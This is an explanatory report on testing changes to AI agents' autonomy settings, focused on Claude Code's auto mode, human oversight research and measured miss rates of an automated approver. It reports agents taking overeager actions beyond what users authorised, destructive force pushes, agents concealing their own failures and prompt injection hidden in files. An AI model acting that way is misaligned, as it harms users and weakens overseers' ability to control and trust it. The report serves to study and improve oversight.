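# Testing Changes to the Autonomy Settings of AI Agents

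## Autonomy settings, human control and what a test must measure

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. Agents edit files, run programs, operate web browsers and send messages, and some of these actions do damage that is hard to reverse. Developers therefore give each agent an autonomy setting, a configuration that determines which actions it takes alone, which need approval, and who or what approves them. Requiring a person to approve everything slows work and makes that person less attentive, while requiring no approval lets mistakes go unchecked. Companies keep adjusting the setting between these extremes, and whoever changes it needs to know whether the people and programs around the agent will still notice and stop its mistakes.

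In August 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, changed the default autonomy setting of its coding agent, Claude Code, on several subscription plans. By default, the agent used to ask the developer for approval before most actions. Now a second AI model gives or refuses that approval, unless the developer chooses another setting.

### One coding task under four modes

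*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and acts in an environment. The model itself only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and what to do with it. For example, a call might name the command line and give the command that runs a test suite. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, executes the call and returns the result, and the model then produces its next call. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed products, counted a system as an agent only if it could change things on a computer, choose its own tools and reliably make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions.

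A person or a program can intervene in this cycle before the next action runs, and approve, correct or stop that action. The control loop is the cycle together with this point of intervention. The most familiar way to intervene is through a permission prompt, where the harness shows the user one proposed action and waits for a yes or a no.

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a date parser that makes her invoicing tests fail, and to push the fix to the branch she shares with a colleague. The agent reads the parser, edits it, runs the tests and pushes. The server rejects the push because the colleague has added a commit in the meantime. The agent then proposes a force push, which would replace the branch on the server with the agent's version and drop the colleague's commit.

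According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, reading is the only thing an agent can do without approval in manual mode. The developer gets separate prompts for the edit, the test run, the push and the force push. The force push is dangerous, but its prompt differs from the one for the harmless push by a single command-line option, and it appears just after she has approved three others.

In plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a plan, and in ordinary sessions it cannot edit the source until she approves. She can change the plan, send the agent back to planning, or accept. According to Anthropic's description of the menu, when she accepts she also chooses between reviewing each edit herself and letting the session continue in auto mode. The plan doesn't cover a force push, because the colleague had not yet committed anything when the agent wrote it. The mode she chose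 when she accepted the plan alone determines whether anyone looks at that command.

In auto mode, a separate model, the approver, reviews actions in the developer's place. Reads and ordinary edits inside the project run without review. The test command and both pushes go to the approver, which by default allows a normal push and blocks a force push. The agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach, perhaps merging the colleague's commit first. The developer can clear the block, but only with a message that names both the force push and the branch. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting her.

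In bypass mode, all of it runs immediately. The force push goes through unless the developer has written a rule that forbids it or the server protects the branch. A few actions still trigger a prompt, such as a command that would delete her home directory. Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where the agent can do little damage.

An autonomy setting includes more than the named mode. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) separates four layers of control: instructions to the agent, permission rules, the sandbox (which limits what a running command can reach) and operating-system isolation. Only the instructions are advisory rather than enforced. Two developers in auto mode may therefore face quite different risks if one has a sandbox and a rule against force pushes and the other has only written "please be careful with git" in a project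 file.

### What is left for the person to do

Feng, McDonald and Zhang define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They distinguish five levels according to the role that remains for the user.

| User's role | How the work proceeds | Controls the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps when invoked | The whole workflow; the agent carries out its own suggestions only after approval |
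| Collaborator | User and agent plan together, divide the tasks and work in parallel | Editing the plan and the agent's output; taking over the agent's work at any time |
| Consultant | The agent plans and works for long stretches and asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, requests for changes, a pause; there may be no way to take over directly |
| Approver | The agent works alone until it meets something it cannot resolve | Supplying credentials, resolving failures, signing off consequential actions |
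| Observer | The agent makes all decisions | Activity logs and an emergency off-switch |

A developer can build any of these around the same model with the same tools, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. They also distinguish it from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form and carry out an intention. For example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has little agency and much autonomy, while an agent with dozens of tools that stops to ask for feedback has much agency and little autonomy.

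Claude Code's modes do not fit neatly into the table. In manual mode a developer must approve nearly every action, whereas the approver in the scheme hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. In auto mode she is closer to an observer, but she can still change the mode mid-session, give new instructions and overrule many of the blocks. The levels are most useful as a checklist of the controls that a change removes. They are a weak measure of risk because, as Feng and colleagues note, an agent that needs one easy approval to act carries a similar risk to a fully autonomous agent that does the same thing unasked. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of the literature on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) object to any single scale of autonomy. They would rather record how much authority the agent has, how long its goals and credentials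 persist, and how directly its actions affect things outside a resettable test environment. These measures would distinguish a change from manual to auto mode on a disposable virtual machine from the same change on a laptop with production passwords.

A user may also have a control without being able to use it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight. Knowledge means adequately understanding what the system can do and how it fails. Observation means seeing and interpreting what it is doing, including its intermediate steps and assumptions. Control means being able to direct the work, for example by limiting tools or requiring confirmation. Intervention means pausing, redirecting, rolling back or shutting down the system in time.

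Their central claim is that intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control, and the force push example supports this. The developer can press a button to refuse the command, but to know that she should, she must understand what a force push does, notice the option in the prompt, and find out that the branch holds a colleague's commit, which the prompt may not show. A rule against force pushes, set up beforehand, would have spared her the decision. Passi and Singh observe that builders tend to supply intervention and some control but neglect knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. They base this on fieldwork in one computational biology laboratory and on the agent systems they looked at, so their argument is well grounded but does not measure how common the problem is.

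The four conditions show that automated approval can also reduce what a developer knows about the agent's work. A permission prompt shows her the command as well as asking for a decision, and she loses that chance to look when a program decides instead. If she had been reading the prompts, she now knows less about how the agent is doing the task, and will be less able to judge its finished work or to take over when the automated approver stops after three blocks. If she had been clicking yes without reading, she has lost very little. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of prompts, which fits either case because most prompts concern harmless actions.

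### Kinds of change, and the dates of this one

Changes to an autonomy setting come in several kinds, and each one touches the control loop at a different point.

- The company sets a new default. All the options remain, and only the starting point moves. The effect depends on how many people never choose for themselves.
- The agent gets a wider set of free actions. Claude Code's accept-edits mode, for example, drops the prompt for file edits and for common commands that create, move or delete files within the project.
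- A program replaces the human approver, as in auto mode.
- A person approves plans instead of steps. People appear to take plans more seriously: according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that they see and 3% of the single prompts. But a plan covers only what the agent foresaw.
- The threshold for asking a person moves. The return to prompts after three blocks in a row is such a threshold. Thresholds can tighten too: in early June 2026 Anthropic (2026) made Claude Code ask before writing certain files that can run code, such as the scripts that a command line executes on starting up, even in accept-edits mode.

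A single release can combine several of these, reducing review in some cases and increasing it in others. For people who had been in manual mode, the August change replaced their own review with a program's. But auto mode also suspends very broad permission rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because such a rule would let almost anything bypass the program. A developer who had written a rule like that and then accepted auto mode ended up with more review of those commands than before. Comparing auto mode with manual mode as the manual describes it would wrongly count her case as a reduction in review, so the baseline for a test has to be the settings people were actually using.

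Anthropic released auto mode in stages, starting with a research preview for its Team plan on 24 March 2026, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). At first, an administrator had to approve the feature before anyone could use it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. In the first days of June, Anthropic offered auto mode as an option to customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. On 10 July, it announced that auto mode was generally available to all Claude Code users.

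Anthropic then announced a change of default on 7 August, and from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported the switch on the day for the technology site 9to5Mac. Users who had already set a different default kept it, though some got a one-time question about switching. Enterprise customers and those who pay through the API or a cloud provider still had to opt in, but Anthropic said it planned to move them to the new default in the following month.

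From version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, Anthropic lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal and editor sessions on every plan and provider, except in organisations with a special configuration for American health-privacy law. Soldani worked with version 2.1.246 on 26 August and version 2.1.322 on 12 November, so this extension came between those dates. Scripted runs, with no person at the keyboard, start in manual mode, where any action that needs approval fails unless the script's author has provided for it. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. That would extend automated approval beyond software development to users who may have no experience with a command line.

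The approver changed over these months. Anthropic added categories of blocked action in versions 2.1.257 and 2.1.261, such as requests for a cloud machine's own credentials. Results for "auto mode" therefore apply to a particular version and month, and a complete description of the setting includes both.

### Why a model's benchmark score cannot settle the matter

Situated testing is testing with the users, tasks, permissions, workload and stakes of the intended deployment, or with a close copy of them. A situated test of auto mode for a payments team would use that team's engineers, repositories, credentials, deadlines and usual number of parallel sessions. If real credentials are too dangerous to expose, the copy should preserve whatever makes the decisions hard. For example, the force-push problem would never arise in a test repository with only one contributor.

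Most published results on agents come from somewhere else. The usual benchmark gives an agent a set of tasks in a resettable environment and counts how many it completes. Zhu and Cai argue that any such result belongs to a configured system, which they write as

S = (M, H, E, U),

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment and U the user or institution that delegates the work. They support the point with research on SWE-agent, a system for repairing software, in which a redesigned set of commands and feedback changed what the same class of model could accomplish. The model's weights had stayed as they were.

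When testing a change of autonomy setting, it helps to treat the approver as a separate part of the system, alongside the model, software, person and environment. The approver may be a program, a person or one followed by the other, and replacing it can alter the other parts. The developer may watch less closely, assign longer tasks or run more sessions at once. The agent receives reasons for refusals and tries another route. A score for the model, obtained without an approver or a person, does not measure any of these effects. A score for the approver alone, on a fixed list of actions, is more relevant, but it holds constant the behaviour of the agent and the person, which a new setting is likely to change.

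Zhu and Cai caution against using the popular "time horizon" measure to argue that a model which can now complete tasks of several hours needs less supervision than its predecessors. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Many deployments demand a success rate far above 50%, and the measure does not estimate how long the agent can safely work unattended.

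Capability benchmarks are relevant to decisions about autonomy, because a more capable agent may attempt fewer dangerous actions, and an agent that scores poorly should not be given more autonomy. But a good score is not enough to show that more autonomy is safe, and developers have published little other evidence that could help. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the underlying model, for only four of the 30 products they examined.

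Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which includes a human user. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user begins to help, at first only by approving and rejecting, then by giving advice, and so on until the agent reaches the target. The least involvement the agent needs to reach the target determines its autonomy level. This would show how much help an agent needs to succeed, which is useful to know before withdrawing that help. It would not show how many harmful actions the user catches, since an agent can complete every task and still leak a password.

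The same paper suggests certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A certificate would hold only for the agent's technical specification and its environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed, for instance if the agent gained a tool that can alter a database. The same applies to test results. If an agent passed a team's tests for auto mode in September and the team connected it to the billing system in October, the tests did not cover the system the team is now running.

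### A simple model of expected harm

A small calculation helps to keep the parts in view. For a given period,

expected harm = sessions × dangerous attempts per session × share not caught × share not undone × severity.

A dangerous attempt is a proposed action that would do harm the user did not ask for. The share not caught is the fraction of dangerous attempts that run despite the approver, the person and any technical barrier, so it is no higher than the approver's miss rate, the share of dangerous attempts that the approver alone lets through. The share not undone is the fraction of executed harmful actions that nobody reverses in time. Severity is the average harm done by each action that is not reversed in time.

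A hypothetical firm runs 1,000 agent sessions a month. It replaces human approval prompts with an automated approver that misses far less, and its developers respond by giving the agent longer tasks.

| | Human approver | Automated approver |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Dangerous attempts per session | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Share not caught | 60% | 20% |
| Share not undone | 50% | 50% |
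| Severity | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Expected harm per month | $6,000 | $8,000 |

Under the old setting, there are 20 dangerous attempts, of which 12 get through and 6 are never reversed. Under the new one, there are 80, of which 16 get through and 8 are never reversed. The approver lets through 20% of dangerous attempts, compared with 60% for the people, but the firm is $2,000 a month worse off.

Since 60% is three times 20%, the break-even point is a tripling of dangerous attempts, and here they have quadrupled. Other factors can move this point. For example, if developers who no longer watch the agent discovered damage later, so that 75% of it remained instead of 50%, attempts could only double before cancelling out the improvement.

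If four times the attempts produce four times the useful work, harm per unit of work has fallen by two thirds, and many managers would accept that. A person whose records the agent leaked would care more about the total harm. A test should report harm per action, per completed task and in total, because a change of setting can improve one figure and worsen another.

The formula multiplies averages, which is valid only when the factors do not vary together. An approver that stops a hundred careless file deletions but misses one leak of customer data has an excellent catch rate and may still have let through most of the harm. The remedy is to do the calculation separately for each class of action, with its own attempts, catch rate and severity, and add up the results. The formula also leaves out false blocks, the harmless actions that an approver refuses. These waste time and can drive users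 to a looser setting, as can too many requests for human approval. Anthropic cites one customer, the payroll company Gusto, that adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks. The calculation therefore has to include sessions that switch modes because of a change.

Each factor has to be observed differently. Sessions and attempts have to be counted in real use, or in a trial long enough for people to change their habits. The share of dangerous actions not caught is hard to measure from ordinary records, because a dangerous action that nobody noticed looks like any other approved action. Testers therefore use actions they already know to be dangerous. To learn what people undo, someone has to follow the work after the session ends. Only the people who own the code and data can judge how severe a lost commit or a leaked file is.

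## What earlier research on automation predicts

Two factors in the expected-harm calculation, the share of dangerous actions not caught and the share not undone, depend partly on the person using the agent. Long before language models existed, psychologists and engineers studied how automation changes human performance, mostly in pilots and industrial plant operators. Their work suggests that automating more of a task improves results while the machine works but worsens recovery when it fails. There is less evidence for the effect on recovery, and people who use agents differ from plant operators in several ways that affect the prediction.

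### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) analyses industrial plants in which a computer runs the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge describes a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, usually checking that the computer is working correctly and stepping in when it isn't.

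Both jobs become harder because the computer does everything else. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, but an expert who has only watched for a long time may overshoot and have to correct, as a novice does. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had gained through manual work, which later generations would never acquire.

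The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. The process is also probably behaving abnormally at that point, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has less.

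Operators cannot monitor automation reliably just by trying harder. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can alert operators to problems, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer makes decisions faster than operators can, using more information, they cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

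The same thing happens on a small scale when repeated blocks in Claude Code's auto mode return the decisions to the developer. Her first decisions may be the hardest of the session, because she has seen none of the earlier prompts and is being asked now because the agent keeps trying things that the automated approver refuses.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on other people's studies, and she limits where it applies. The problem is worst where someone must keep the process running, as with an aircraft in flight. She recommends an automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. Otherwise, she suggests that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or practice on a simulator. Her final irony is that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators rarely have to intervene.

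### Experiments in which the automation fails

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris tested part of this argument. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes recommendations or decisions in a specialist's place, and varied how much control the person kept. When the system failed and people had to continue by themselves, those with lower situation awareness took longer to decide. Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next.

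How much awareness people lost depended considerably on the level of control. Endsley and Kiris thought the loss most likely came from the change from active to passive processing, because people who work out an answer themselves understand the situation better than people who receive one. If they are right, a developer who reads every command in auto mode's log could still know less about the work than one who had to decide whether to allow each one.

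Results like these encouraged the belief that a medium degree of automation gives most of the benefit while keeping the person involved enough to take over. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes this assumption, and a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments tested it more widely. Three of the meta-analysis's four authors, including Wickens and Onnasch, later summarised and defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. DOA stands for degree of automation, and the "lumberjack effect" is their name for the trade-off, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

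Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked these degrees from lowest to highest, ranked the results in the same way, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means that a measure always rose with automation, −1 means that it always fell, and 0 means that there was no consistent relation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation | Results of individual experiments |
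|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | 16 | +0.51 | 12 better, 1 worse, 3 no relation |
| Main task, after automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 | 5 worse, 1 better, 3 no relation |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 | 6 lower, 2 higher, 4 no relation |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 worse, 2 better, 4 no relation |

The benefit to routine performance is the best supported of these results. The damage to recovery appears in five of nine experiments, and the loss of awareness in five of eleven. Because the method counts only whether a difference was statistically significant, the averages show the direction of an effect but little about its size. The method also counts a small experiment that missed a real difference as showing no relation.

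The researchers found no medium level of automation that avoided the trade-off between routine performance and performance after a breakdown, but the trade-off became much sharper once automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that crossed this threshold, the correlation between the level of automation and routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. The second figure comes from only two experiments, both by members of the research group that did the meta-analysis, so it is a good hypothesis but not an established fact. An agent is already past the threshold in manual mode, since it proposes the actions. In auto mode, the person also stops deciding whether each action should run.

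Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, so it is unclear whether training protects people. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) tested twelve professional pilots, who tracked, monitored and selected targets in a flight simulation. They responded faster in the monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The result shows that professionals can be affected, but a simulator study of twelve pilots cannot establish how many are.

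Other experiments found the opposite. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which 30 people did a control task at various levels of automation, with several failures. It is one of the two experiments in the meta-analysis where awareness improved with automation. Workload also rose, and recovery was almost unrelated to the degree of automation.

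The most direct challenge to the predicted trade-off comes from the nuclear industry. For *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scope power plant simulator. Awareness increased with automation, and neither workload nor performance during failures changed as predicted. In a separate commentary, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that such experiments can predict performance in reasonably complex systems, because they regard the behaviour of these systems as essentially unpredictable.

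Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear study had not tested the effect properly. The automation was a computerised procedure system that guided the crews through their steps. It kept working when a valve failed to close, and a working aid may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. The awareness measure covered which plant parameters were important, not what state they were in. The study did not measure routine performance, and with eight crews in each condition it may have been too small to detect a difference. The crews' own ratings did point towards the predicted loss of involvement.

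These are good reasons not to treat the study as a refutation, but they are not evidence that the trade-off occurs in real control rooms. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open.

### What a trial has to include

If more automation helps while everything works and hurts when something fails, a trial that measures only routine output will tend to favour more autonomy. Suppose a new setting saves *g* minutes in a normal session and costs an extra *c* minutes of recovery in a session with a failure. If a fraction *p* of sessions contain a failure, the average gain per session is

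(1 − p) × g − p × c,

and the new setting is worthwhile only if *p* is below g / (g + c).

A hypothetical team's new autonomy setting saves 10 minutes in a normal session, but the team spends an extra 15 hours (900 minutes) on repairs when people who no longer follow the work miss a failure. The setting breaks even at a failure rate of 10/910, about 1.1%. If the true rate is 2%, the team loses about 8 minutes per session on average. But a trial of 50 sessions has a 36% chance of containing no failures, in which case it would show a saving of 10 minutes per session. Even a trial with one failure gives a very poor estimate of how much time a failure takes to repair.

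Testers therefore have to put failures into the trial, and the nuclear dispute shows that the type of failure matters. Taking a test server offline, like the stuck valve, would test how well the developer and the agent cope with a broken environment. To learn what happens when the automated approver itself fails, testers need cases in which it allows a harmful command, or stops working and hands decisions back to the developer.

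The timing of failures also affects a trial's results. People tend to rely too much on automation that has worked well for a long time, so a trial that introduces a failure in the first five minutes would miss much of this effect. Frequent failures would teach participants to expect them. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising the rate of computer failure makes operators distrust the system, so a trial that did this would measure unusually suspicious users. A rare failure after a long run of smooth work is closer to ordinary use, but it yields little data per participant.

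Testers should record each part of recovery separately: whether the person notices the problem, how long it takes, whether she identifies the cause, and how much damage remains when she has finished. To measure awareness, they can pause the session and ask what the agent has changed and what it will do next. The questions have to be about the current state, because a developer may know that overwriting a shared branch is dangerous without knowing that this branch holds a colleague's commit. Wickens and colleagues drew the same distinction for the nuclear crews.

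A single session can detect a temporary loss of awareness, but not the decline in skill that Bainbridge described, which develops over months or years. Detecting that decline requires retesting the same people after long use, or comparing them with colleagues who kept a setting with more human review. This comparison is weak if people chose their own settings, because those who kept more review may already have been more careful.

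### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that Bainbridge's problem has returned in a worse form. A user trying to get her own work done must also oversee the agent, judging each step and foreseeing its consequences. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can review them. As the work becomes routine, she relies on quick judgements and does less of the reasoning that would keep her able to check the agent, so she becomes worse at overseeing it.

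Automation bias and anchoring make this worse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can also make a person miss a problem because the system did not raise it. Anchoring makes a person more likely to agree with the system's answer if she sees it before forming her own. A permission prompt encourages both because it presents a decision the agent has already made, often with a fluent explanation.

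Mitchell and colleagues add a consequence that did not arise in the plants Bainbridge described. Developers use people's reactions to train models and evaluate agents. If a tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer counts her approval as success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which make the next overseer even less careful. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers treat approval as a sign of careful checking and overseers approve without checking carefully. Mitchell and colleagues propose auditing approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality.

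They call this feedback loop "potential" and don't show it happening in a deployed agent. There is better evidence for its separate links, but much of it comes from chatbots. For example, people prefer and trust flattering models over less flattering ones, and users gave favourable ratings to conversations with Claude in which their beliefs or actions became less well matched to reality. Neither finding involves someone approving an agent's actions.

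Support for the other claims also varies. Research on coding agents supports the claim that experienced developers take shortcuts when reviewing the agents' work, and experiments have shown agents concealing their own failures. The claim that overseers get worse over time is based on older automation research, studies of other AI tools and people's own reports. One of the cited studies found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is quite a different task from supervising an agent. The paper's central claim is therefore a plausible prediction, but few long-term studies have tested it on agent users.

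One of the three objections the paper discusses is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan of many steps is under way. They also think capabilities are improving too quickly for habits to catch up. Their reply explains why adapting would be harder, but it doesn't establish that people will fail to adapt. Measuring the same users repeatedly would be more informative than either the objection or the reply.

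Another objection is that better explanations, traces and logs will solve the problem. The researchers partly agree, and they recommend grouping related changes for review and stopping for verification before consequential actions. But explanations can be wrong, people seldom study them closely, and reading them takes attention that long sessions deplete. No interface gives a tired person a break or moves a review to someone who understands the code. The researchers' reply to this objection is persuasive because it concerns working conditions that software alone does not control.

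Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect better alignment, meaning agents that more reliably do what people want, to remove the need for oversight. They argue that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that no agent can avoid failing someone when users' needs conflict. They add that training on human preferences cannot solve the problem if the raters have stopped checking, but this depends on their feedback loop, which remains untested. They observe that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models, so human ratings may not provide a reliable correction. That trend would also weaken the loop, because careless human approvals would have less influence on training.

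They recommend letting agents take some actions freely, so that people can save their attention for decisions that need judgement, and using automated checks to supplement human review. Their argument therefore does not simply favour manual prompts over an automated approver. Auto mode is similar to what they recommend, but in most cases its automated check replaces human review. By their reasoning, the result would depend on whether the developer uses the attention she saves to review the work or to start another session.

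### How far agent users resemble pilots and plant operators

Unlike pilots and nuclear operators, who receive long training and must hold a licence, many agent users receive no training, and some will be unable to read the commands that a program approves for them. Experienced developers may now be like the first generation of operators Bainbridge described, drawing on what they learned by writing code themselves. A beginner who works through an agent from the start has no earlier skill to lose and, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, may never develop the expertise to oversee it. A trial that recruits only senior engineers would miss this effect on beginners.

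The plant operator's job is also to watch the process, whereas the agent's user wants a finished invoice system or a booked trip, and every refusal delays her own work. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody approve an output they benefit from, which is rarely possible for someone working alone. In the 2014 meta-analysis, the number of tasks people did at once did not noticeably change the trade-off. But the experimenters assigned all of those tasks, and no participant had a personal interest in letting the automation continue.

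In other respects, the agent's user has an easier job than a control-room operator, who may have seconds to react. An agent can wait at a permission prompt for hours. Stopping a coding session also usually does little harm, and Bainbridge recommends simply shutting down in such cases. Version control can preserve earlier code, so a developer can often inspect and reverse the agent's work at her own pace. These advantages disappear for actions such as sending an email or publishing a password.

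When the expert system broke down in the laboratory, it stopped, and people knew they had to take over. An agent's failure is usually less obvious. A harmful force push, for example, looks like another completed step. Bainbridge described a closer parallel in plants whose automatic controllers compensated for a developing fault, hiding it until it was beyond control. Results on whether people notice a problem may therefore transfer better to agents than results on how quickly people resume a task.

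The half-hour vigilance limit applies to displays where very little happens, so it fits a developer watching an agent in auto mode better than one answering a prompt every minute. How well attention holds up over many similar decisions is a separate question, which researchers have since tested directly by planting dangerous requests among harmless ones.

Partly automated cars may be the closest earlier parallel to AI agents, because their drivers are ordinary people trying to get somewhere. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, while others did not, and that findings on mental workload are also mixed.

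A car or a power plant also behaves much the same from one month to the next. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that theories of situation awareness depend on this stability. In those theories, people gradually improve their understanding by comparing what they expected with what happened. An agent works out its course of action as it goes, and its behaviour can change when the developer updates the model, its instructions or its tools, sometimes without the user knowing. The argument is theoretical, and Lou and colleagues offer it as a research agenda. If it is correct, a user's experience with an agent can go out of date, and an accurate sense of when to trust one version may mislead her about the next.

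## Tests of the automated approver on recorded and simulated actions

Testers can run an automated approver on thousands of actions without recruiting users, which makes it the easiest part of auto mode to measure. Some tests replay actions that agents attempted in earlier sessions. Others give an agent artificial tasks and record which actions the approver allows. The published miss rates for Claude Code's approver range from about 6% to 81%, and the choice of test actions seems to account for most of that spread.

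### How the approver decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version released in March 2026. Claude Code sorted each proposed action into one of three tiers. The first held tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allowed. The second held edits to files inside the project folder. Anthropic did not send these edits to the approver because developers can inspect them later through version control and because checking each one would slow down routine coding. The approver checked only the third tier, which held shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, file changes elsewhere on the computer, and the start of a subagent (a second agent that takes over part of the task).

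The approver was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, following written instructions. It decided in two stages. The first was a fast filter that gave a one-word answer and was instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter allowed the action, the action ran. Otherwise, the model received the same material again with an instruction to reason through the case, and its second answer was final.

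The instructions listed more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as destroying data, sending it externally, switching off logging, or skipping review on shared systems. They also told the approver to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user said otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" did not permit the agent to delete a batch of them.

The approver received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removed the agent's own explanations because they might have swayed the approver toward a bad decision. It also removed tool results, because these can contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file to hijack the agent. In Anthropic's trials, restoring this material made the approver worse at catching dangerous actions. The approver missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only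 the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

A drawback of this design is that the approver can't check facts about the environment. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the approver can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. In the force-push example, the approver would not receive the server's message rejecting the first push, which is the only sign that a colleague has added a commit, so it has to block the force push on general grounds.

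A program separate from the approver scans tool results for injected instructions and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The approver can stop the agent from delegating a task to a subagent, but it can only attach a warning to the work the subagent returns. When the approver blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. If the number of blocks reaches a limit, an interactive session returns to manual prompts, but a scripted run ends because no one is there to answer them.

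### Anthropic's three test sets

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary sessions. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went further than the user had authorised, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside.

| Test set | Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False-block rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
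| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage is meant to release harmless actions that the filter has flagged, and it released about 95% of them. It also released about 11% of the flagged overeager actions and 4% of the flagged leaks. Without this stage, auto mode would be nearly unusable, because the filter alone would have an 83% chance of blocking at least one command in a session with 20 harmless commands, assuming that blocks are independent. With both stages, the chance is 8%.

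If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous because the agent was overeager, adding the second stage would let through about one more of those 10 and avoid blocking about 810 harmless actions. A team might accept that tradeoff if the danger is a deleted scratch file, but not if it is a leak of customer records. Anthropic later treated leaks more strictly, and says that by August they belonged to a category the approver is designed never to allow, even when the user asks.

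The 17% figure rests on very few cases. Anthropic gives only the percentage, but nine misses is the only count out of 52 that rounds to it. The 95% Wilson interval shows which underlying miss rates are reasonably compatible with such a count. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96, the ends of the interval are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

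With nine misses in 52 dangerous actions, the 95% confidence interval for the approver's miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The 1,000 artificial leaks give a much narrower interval, from 4.4% to 7.3%. To measure a miss rate near 17% to within five percentage points either way, testers would need about 220 real dangerous actions. These are hard to collect because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to capture and label it.

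The calculation also treats the result as a simple count, which may be wrong. No whole number out of 52 gives the filter's 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.

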